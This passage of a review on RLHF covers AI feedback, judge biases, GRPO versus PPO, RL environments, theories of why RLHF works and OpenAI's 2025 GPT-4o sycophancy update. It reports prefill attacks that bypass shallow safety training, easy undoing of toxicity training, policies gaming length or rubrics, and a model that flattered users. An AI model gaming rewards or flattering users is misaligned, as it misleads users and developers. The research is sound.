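The second stage is RLHF with a language model, instead of people, judging which answers are less harmful. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which one better follows a principle, and its choices become preference pairs. Bai and colleagues mixed these with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

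Crowdworkers judged the resulting model at least as harmless as models trained on human labels for harm. This is partly because they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and reducing evasiveness was one of the method's aims. The saving was only partial, because the process began with a model trained on human feedback and kept human labels for helpfulness. Speed may be the method's more lasting advantage, since developers who want to change what counts as harmful can edit a sentence and generate new labels instead of briefing a new group of workers.

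### Does AI feedback work as well as human feedback?

Bai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of label, so they couldn't say how AI feedback alone compares with human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made that comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing human comparisons and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, judge the same pairs. The model first wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability that each answer was better. They trained one reward model on the human judgments and another on PaLM 2 L's, and used each to train a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 L. People then judged the results without help from a model.

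| What people judged | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first and third rows are not statistically significant. When people compared the two kinds of summary directly, they preferred each equally often. The starting model's harmless rate was 64%, so AI feedback improved it twice as much as human feedback did.

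This happened even though the AI-trained reward models were worse at predicting human choices, with 67.8% accuracy on helpful dialogue against 76.0% for the reward model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be. Small differences in the labels could still matter. A better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred summaries from the resulting policy 59% of the time, though that comparison involved only two policies.

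Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, making the AI label about 11 times cheaper. The human figure is Google Cloud's rate for a worker to read about 300 words. The AI figure covers two readings of each pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. Lambert's later prices imply that AI labels are at least 500 times cheaper. Part of the gap between the estimates probably comes from the kind of worker, since Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training labellers or hiring experts.

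The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) estimates savings of 11 to 26 times, but it takes its upper price for human labels from Lee and colleagues and assumes that synthetic and human pairs are equally useful. All of these ratios depend heavily on the skill of the person the developer would otherwise have hired.

AI feedback can also make it cheaper to keep the reward up to date. Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model with a language model that scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to go stale. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, when both methods used the same small judge. This approach saves money on labels but adds to the computing bill, because the developer has to run the judge on every answer.

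### The biases of an AI judge

These results come from short tasks and 2023 models, so they don't show whether a model can replace a specialist who checks a long technical answer. AI judges also make some errors that people are less likely to make. Song describes evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and whichever answer comes first.

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing the model each pair twice, in opposite orders. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. They used both orders because averaging the two verdicts cancels much of this bias. For the other biases, Song lists adjusting for length and using a judge from a different family as remedies.

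Such biases are worse for training than ordinary noise. Collecting more labels averages out unrelated mistakes by human labellers, but it doesn't correct a judge that always gives extra credit for length, and the policy will learn to write at length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, treats AI labels as a biased stand-in for the probability that a human prefers each answer. On this view, the size of the bias and its effect on the final policy are what matter, and a low price per label reduces neither.

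### Keeping a few people

The natural compromise is to have a model judge most pairs and people judge the rest. One version uses the human labels to measure the model's bias. Suppose a model prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and people who see a random sample of the same pairs prefer it in 60%. The developer can then estimate roughly how much to correct the other labels, and a few thousand human judgments may be enough for this. The 2026 statistical review describes recent work that combines many AI labels with a small amount of good human data and proves that, under stated conditions, the combination can recover people's actual preferences.

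Another version sends people only the hard cases. Lee and colleagues' swapping test would be a simple way to find some of them, though they didn't use it for this purpose. A person could judge the pairs for which the model's choice changes when the order is swapped, which with PaLM 2 L would be 18% of the pairs. At $5 each, the human judgments for a set of 100,000 comparisons would then cost $90,000 instead of $500,000, and at Lambert's prices the AI readings would add at most $2,000.

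But this test catches only a bias towards an answer's position. A judge that favours long answers will pick the longer one in either order, so its mistakes will look like easy cases and no person will see them. To find such mistakes, a developer would also need to send people some randomly chosen pairs.

Pooling human and AI labels may achieve little. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both for summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. They suggest it might work better to train on AI feedback first and then collect the more expensive human judgements on the improved model's answers.

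### When does dropping the critic save money?

DPO removes reinforcement learning entirely, including the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, removes only the critic.

A reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, so if a long solution fails, the single score doesn't show where it went wrong. The critic addresses this by estimating the likely final reward at each point along the way. PPO gives credit to tokens after which this estimate rises, and the amount of credit is called the advantage. But the critic is another large network to store and train, and its estimates can be wrong.

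GRPO has the policy answer each prompt several times and uses the group's average reward in place of the critic's estimate:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four attempts at a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so even the sound steps in a failed solution get −1. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

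After R1, most open-source developers stopped using critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues tested that choice at Scale AI in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), using over 1,200 training runs. Most runs involved simulated control tasks, such as moving a pendulum, and 96 involved language models that solved maths problems or worked in a computer terminal. The researchers varied the batch size (the number of attempts behind each policy update) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

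PPO generally did better with small batches. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 attempts, their scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computing. In maths, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or scored higher at 1,024 and above.

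They explain the reversal by how well each method estimates the direction in which the policy should move. For a batch of size B, the expected match with the true direction is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

The number c is the best match the method can reach however many attempts it uses, with 1 being a perfect match. The number ν measures how much chance affects the method's estimates. A critic lowers ν, but its errors may also lower c. Larger batches reduce the effect of ν but don't change c.

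Suppose, using invented values, that PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, PPO's match is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.30. At 10,000, PPO's match is 0.90, close to its ceiling, and GRPO's is higher at 0.95. The two are equal at a batch size of about 3,700.

Wei and colleagues checked this formula directly only in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true direction from about two million attempts. They also found that the critic helps more on longer tasks. On the pendulum task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when an attempt had five actions, and 65,536 when it had 200.

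GRPO is simpler and needs less memory than PPO, but it saves computing mostly in large batches, which small teams are least able to run. The language models tested had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the terminal comparison used one training run per setting. The critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests used for grading. Developers whose rewards come from human preferences may have nothing comparable to give a critic, so PPO's advantage could be smaller for them.

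### Paying for fewer idle processors

Some systems reduce the cost of training without changing the learning method. In ordinary RLHF, the processors that update the policy sit idle while others generate answers, and those that finish generating early sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rents processors only while there is work for them. It predicts the length of each answer from earlier training steps and groups prompts with similar predictions, so that some processors finish early and the system can release them. It also processes each prompt once and shares the result among all the attempts to answer it. In a test without this sharing, repeating that work took about 22% of GPU time.

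They report that training ran up to 1.35 times as fast as on the best existing system and used up to 44.8% less GPU time. These figures come from two machines with eight GPUs each and a simulation of a larger cluster. The system shouldn't affect the quality of training, unlike systems that keep the hardware busy by letting the policy learn from slightly outdated answers.

The value of such a saving depends on the kind of training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training cost $10,000, so a 44.8% cut would save $4,480, enough to buy about 900 human comparisons at $5 each. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $202,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour, so the same cut would save about $90,000.

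### Rewards from a check, and the price of building one

Verifiable rewards remove the judge. Each reward then costs almost nothing, but someone has to build the task and the check that scores it.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this works for coding. One automated project, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. A language model wrote installation instructions for each piece of software, and the system ran the tests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposed changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

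Tasks in an office or a web browser need more manual work. Developers build RL environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise, and more than 35 companies now sell them. According to Kourabi and Patel, a working copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 sites would cost $10 million, which is within the earlier range of estimates for all of Llama 2's preference labels. These figures come from analysts, not the laboratories, and exclude the cost of computing.

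An environment has a financial advantage over preference labels because a laboratory can buy it once and use it for later models. Its tests don't become outdated when the policy changes. However, an environment may become too easy, and it covers only its own kind of task. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which sells environments, said that skills learned this way carry over to new situations to some extent but with "fundamental limitations". If so, laboratories will have to keep buying environments. The executive also said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

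People are still part of the process. Kourabi and Patel describe doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks, write model solutions and decide what should earn a reward, on contracts that usually last at least three months. They also write many of the rubrics, which are lists of criteria for work that has no single right answer. A rubric for a medical reply might include mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and telling the patient when to seek help. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats rubrics as an extension of AI feedback, since a language model usually has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Narrow criteria reduce the influence of the judge's general preferences, but they don't remove its biases, and a policy can learn to meet the criteria without giving a good answer.

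### Did someone else pay for the stronger model?

Critics can object that the cheap methods only look cheap because they rely on an expensive model. This is clearly true of distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas GRPO would give it one number for the whole attempt. This method avoids the expense of buying labels, but it needs a teacher, and the student is unlikely to learn what the teacher doesn't know.

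AI feedback often works in a similar way. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on a language model's labels is a form of distillation. Their main labelling model was much larger than the policy it helped to train, and constitutional AI began with a model that had already been trained with RLHF.

The objection doesn't apply to every method, though. DPO can use any preference pairs, GRPO can use any reward, and better scheduling needs no teacher. A test suite can reward a solution that no existing model could have written.

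Lee and colleagues also tested the objection on AI feedback itself. When they replaced the large judge for summaries with a model the same size as the policy, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge. In helpful dialogue, the judge that scored answers directly was the same model that training started from, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. None of these judges had been through reinforcement learning, so the improvement didn't come from an earlier round of RLHF. However, they had learned to follow instructions from examples, which also cost money. The small judge was also much less reliable, agreeing with human choices on summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one.

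A small developer may not need to care much how a stronger model was trained, because somebody else has already paid for the training and the developer pays only for each query. A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to query. It can use its current model as a judge or write more tests, but where both fall short it still needs subject experts. Lee and colleagues recommend expert human judgement as the standard for medicine, law and employment, where it is also likely to be most expensive.

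## Why does RLHF work, as far as anyone knows?

DPO removes the reward model, AI feedback replaces the human judge, and GRPO removes the critic, yet models trained in these ways often do about as well as models trained with the full method. It is therefore hard to say which part of RLHF produces the improvement. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and they disagree partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

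Understanding RLHF can mean at least three things. A theory of the objective describes the best possible policy, given the rewards and the KL penalty. An account of the network would show what training changes in a model's parameters and how those changes alter its answers. Predictive understanding would let a developer look at a set of preference pairs and say how a model trained on them would behave. The opacity criticism is about prediction, but most of the research concerns the objective or the network.

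### Reweighting what the model could already say

The closed-form solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior, the reward as evidence about which answers are good, and the ideal policy as the posterior. In the earlier two-answer example, the starting model favoured A over B by four to one. With β at 0.5, B's one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of B by 7.4. The new odds are 1.85 to one in favour of B, which is the 65% probability found earlier.

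This reading explains what the KL penalty is for. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Asked to name a cat, the model would always suggest the same name. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking, because it would happen even if the reward captured human taste perfectly. The penalty changes the task from finding one best answer to matching a range of answers, so the model stays fluent and varied.

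Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model towards a reweighted version of itself, and that the pursuit of reward is incidental. Their main evidence comes from removing one part of the method at a time. Reinforcement learning without the penalty for drifting from the original model has produced repetitive or broken text in translation, summarisation, story writing and other tasks. Generative distributional control, which keeps the target distribution but doesn't use reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to the standard method's.

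The penalty may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues had found that, at a given distance, the penalty let a policy score higher on its reward model but no higher on the gold reward. PPO also limits the size of each step, which already keeps the policy near its starting point to some extent. The Bayesian result describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and real training runs usually stop well before that.

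Korbak and colleagues concede that their theory gives little help with choosing settings. They also say that it doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. One extra assumption gets close. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The closed-form solution then raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a divergence K of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

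gain = σ × √(2K)

This has the same √K as Aouad and colleagues' formula for the best achievable gain. It would describe a real run only if the policy stayed close to the ideal one for some value of β throughout, which PPO doesn't guarantee.

A bigger weakness is that "what the model could already say" excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability. With β at 0.1, a reward 1.4 points higher than every other answer's would make a one-in-a-million answer about as likely as all the others combined. The formula therefore permits drastic changes, but training is unlikely to produce them, because a policy that learns from its own attempts would have to generate about a million answers before it tried that one. The claim works better as a description of what training can reach from a given starting point than as a limit on what RLHF could achieve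 in principle.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF makes acceptable answers more likely, but the proof assumes that the reward model correctly reflects which answers are acceptable.

### Does RLHF only bring out existing ability?

A stronger claim is that post-training adds almost no ability. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

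"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a pre-trained model, called LIMA, that was fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples without RLHF. LIMA did better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and its answers were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. GPT-4 generally beat LIMA, though when GPT-4 was the judge, it rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time.

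Lin and colleagues went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) and did no training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three fixed example exchanges before each question. They report that Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, prompted this way, did better than versions of the same models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone or with fine-tuning followed by RLHF.

These results show that a model can learn the manner of a helpful assistant with very little training. They are weaker evidence about ability, because both projects relied mainly on comparisons of open-ended answers, where manner strongly affects which answer is preferred. LIMA was also less reliable on safety, responding safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

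Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance kept rising and roughly fitted the formula

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but there was no sign of the early plateau that the hypothesis seemed to imply.

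They then sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. This supports half of the hypothesis, since style is quick to learn but accuracy takes more examples. However, the work used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly test RLHF. It also came from Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits if more data is better.

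Both sides may be right, because they measured different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis as a claim about the length of computer programs. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, as

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

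The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters, and its length in bits measures how much information it adds to the model. Under this version of the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pre-trained model is available.

Finding the shortest program is mathematically impossible in general, so the researchers searched for short ones that worked. On a set of school maths problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it only to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. A little information therefore brings out most of the performance, and the rest takes far more, which is consistent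 with Raghavendra and colleagues' rising curves.

Human preferences also carry little information. A plain choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta used for Llama 2 contained at most 175 kilobytes of human judgement. The prompts and written examples added more, but the comparisons can't have supplied much of the information in the finished model.

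Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested how post-training changes these lengths. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score. After post-training, adding more than 10,000 bits made almost no difference. On this account, post-training makes existing ability easy to reach. But the developers of both model families tested had included training data for these maths and instruction-following tests in post-training, which could explain part of the drop. The results also reflect post-training as a whole, which covers much more than RLHF.

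One drawback of the definition is that it counts the length of the final program but ignores the work of finding it. A short program may take an enormous search to find, much as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess. If post-training is mostly this kind of search, it can be "superficial" by this definition and still be expensive.

### How deep does safety training go?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared the original and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama-2. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows naturally from that opening. An attacker who can force the response to begin with a phrase that agrees to the request therefore gets past most of the training.

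Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training method and that developers can avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with ordinary DPO on three models, measuring how strongly each suppresses every token of 200 unsafe responses. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. The models trained with the curriculum also better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of a response.

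Models may also detect harm far into an answer, where they no longer act on it. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserted it partway through harmful answers, then looked at the model's internal activity at that point. The further into the answer they inserted it, the more easily a simple classifier could use that activity to tell harmful text from harmless. The hypothesis therefore fits safety in one respect, because the model contains the information needed to refuse. But ordinary training fails to teach it to use that information after the first few words.

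### Are answers easier to judge than to write?

None of this explains why developers train a separate reward model, when DPO trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. Turning comparisons into a reward model can lose information but can't add any, and the new answers that the policy writes during training contain no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

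In practice, online and offline training produce different results. In one experiment, Pythia models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO algorithm for both routes so that only the data differed. In the offline version, the model learned from the original human comparisons. In the online version, it wrote 25 new summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. Online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO on the same comparisons.

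One explanation is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A few examples could teach that rule, but learning to solve the maze directly from examples means learning which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to find simple rules first, so a reward model can learn to judge summaries from fewer comparisons than a policy needs to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under the reward model's simple rule.

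They tested several rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely helped, though it should have if extra pairs merely made the optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, which suggests that any advantage reward models have doesn't come from learning from more varied data. They also found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the size of the policy, as one would expect if judging summaries is easy.

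The most telling test was to remove the difference in difficulty. They did this in two ways:

- **Make writing simpler.** They asked for summaries of only two words. There is then little planning to do, so writing is about as easy as judging. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Make judging harder.** They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that depends on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To predict this score, a judge would need to know the human summary for every post, and anyone who knew those could simply copy them out. Online training brought no improvement, although a further pass of offline training still raised the score slightly.

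This is unusually good evidence for an explanation of RLHF, because the theory predicted where the benefit would disappear. Still, the two-word result could have other explanations. A model has far fewer sensible options when it writes two words, so fresh samples might add less for reasons unrelated to the theory. The experiments also covered only one task and one family of models. Hou and colleagues had found that a larger reward model brought modest gains on maths and coding, so judging may not be so easy there. In Ivison and colleagues' broader comparison, PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points.

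Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis. If it's right, it explains why learning through a reward model can beat learning from the pairs directly, but not why either method makes a model more helpful.

### How much of the gain is length and style?

RLHF may improve helpfulness less than it seems to, because if judges like long answers, a policy can win comparisons by writing more. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigates this link between length and RLHF, and figures from studies described earlier give an idea of its size. Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of their largest model's advantage to longer summaries. In Google's comparison of human and AI feedback, adjusting for length removed about half of the advantage that the model trained on human feedback had over its starting model in summaries, but only about a fifth in helpful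 dialogue. The advantage here is the trained model's win rate above 50%, the rate at which the two models would be equal.

Length explains a substantial part of the gain in some tasks and little in others, but some gain remained in each of these cases after adjusting for length. That adjustment may remove too much, since some long answers are better because they include something the short ones left out.

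Style can mislead a judge far more than these figures suggest. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 conversational examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The conversational copy answered 14.7% of the test problems correctly and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the conversational copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. But on multi-step questions the same judge preferred the more accurate model, so the problem depends on the task.

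That result weakens some of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a judge who rewards style will make style look sufficient. It also means that win rates alone can't establish that RLHF has made a model better at tasks that have a right answer.

### What changes inside the network?

Researchers can also study what training does by examining a model's internal computation. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for one behaviour, toxic language, in a small model, GPT2-medium. Parts of such a model consist of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers), scaled by how active the neuron is, to the model's running computation. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

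To find neurons linked to toxicity, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal activity, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then picked out the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the classifier's "toxic" direction. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text then reduced its toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic neurons' vectors barely changed, and every other part of the model changed only slightly. Together, these small changes shifted the model's activity away from the conditions that set off the toxic neurons. The model could still produce toxic text, and a simple intervention restored the old behaviour. This gives a concrete reason why people can sometimes undo safety training so easily.

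In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute part of this account. One of them, Andrew Lee, led the earlier work. The team agrees that the toxic neurons survive training but doubts that reducing their activity explains most of the improvement. To test this, they took each pre-trained model before DPO and set the activity of chosen neurons to their post-DPO levels. If those neurons were responsible, toxicity should fall about as much as it does with DPO.

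| Model | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

The original explanation works best for the model it came from, and even there it accounts for only about a quarter of the effect. Yang and colleagues found small shifts across all the neurons instead. Slightly more than half of the neurons came to push less towards toxic language and the rest pushed more, so the improvement was the difference between two large opposing changes. In the helpful shifts, neurons that pointed towards toxicity became less active and neurons that pointed away from it became more active.

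When researchers copied over all the helpful shifts, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, but not quite as far in Llama and Gemma. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they had selected exactly the neurons that DPO had moved in the right direction. A better test used the pattern to change a model directly, without using DPO or a DPO-trained copy. This matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity, but the text scored worse on F1, a measure of how well it matched real Wikipedia passages. In Llama, the version that equalled DPO's toxicity score had an F1 score of 0.196 instead of 0.221.

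Other researchers have traced the effects of safety training to small parts of a network. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several studies that locate them in a few directions or circuits, and Yang and colleagues mention one in which removing 3% of the parameters undid the training. Both kinds of finding can be true, because removing a small part of a network can disable a behaviour that also depends on other parts.

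### What does the reward contribute?

If training mostly redirects abilities that the model already has, the quality of the reward might matter less than the strength of the training signal it gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A policy learns by comparing the rewards of its own answers, so if those rewards are nearly equal, it gets almost no signal about how to change. The extreme case is GRPO's group of four attempts with identical rewards, from which the policy learns nothing.

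They measure the separation with the reward variance, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean over the answers that the policy is likely to give. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3)

Suppose one reward model scores a policy's three usual answers at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both models rank the answers perfectly, but the second model's scores have 1,600 times less variance, so this lower limit on training time is about 12 times higher. Multiplying every score by a constant may not help, because the reward model's large score gaps may be between answers that the policy rarely gives.

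In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models and measured its true improvement with a separate high-quality reward model. One of the rewards ranked every pair correctly, but its scores fell in a narrow range. Pythia improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

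These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold generally. In longer runs, less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and sometimes made the policy worse. The best reward model also depended on which policy it was training. A developer therefore can't assume that the most accurate reward model will train the best policy. The result may also help explain why Google's AI-trained reward models did as well as human-trained ones despite lower accuracy, though nobody measured their variance.

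Shao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can improve when its reward contains no information. They worked with verifiable rewards, so their study is not about RLHF itself. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, they trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 maths test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

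This is surprising because random rewards favour no answer over any other, so their effects should cancel out on average. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **Clipping.** The training algorithm limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit amplifies the model's existing habits, and that Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to suit maths.
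- **Memorised answers.** Qwen may have seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case and reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on fresh problems.
- **Model strength.** Others calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach anything, and report gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family.

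The dispute is unresolved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against memorisation because its training problems don't appear in Qwen's listed sources, but that list may be incomplete. It finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had a leaked answer, which is much of what it sets out to show.

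A higher score after RLHF doesn't prove that the feedback taught the model anything. To show that it did, researchers need to compare the result with training on uninformative feedback, test more than one family of models, and use questions written after the models' pre-training.

### How far each kind of understanding goes

The objective is the best understood of the three. Anyone who knows the rewards can write down the ideal policy, and theorists know when different methods should reach it. They know less about what happens with limited data and limited training, which every developer has. The work on easy judging and on reward variance is useful because it deals with those conditions.

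Much less is known about how RLHF changes the network itself. Studies of how training reduces toxicity used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and toxicity is a behaviour that a simple classifier can detect. In these studies, the model keeps the ability to produce toxic text after training, but in less than a year researchers had revised the explanation of how it avoids doing so. No comparable explanation exists for a broad quality such as helpfulness.

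Researchers have made a few successful predictions about RLHF. Swamy and colleagues correctly forecast that online training would lose its advantage on two unusual tasks, and reward variance helps predict which reward models will make training slow. Both predictions concern how well or how fast training will work, by a measure chosen in advance. OpenAI could not have used either to predict that InstructGPT would start following instructions in other languages, and the opacity criticism is about surprises of that kind.

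## Can developers predict and inspect what a round of training does?

InstructGPT's skill in other languages was a welcome surprise. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, unexpectedly made the model flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI usually develops several changes to a model separately, tests each one, and combines them into a single update. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its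 primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though both signals still give the same scores.

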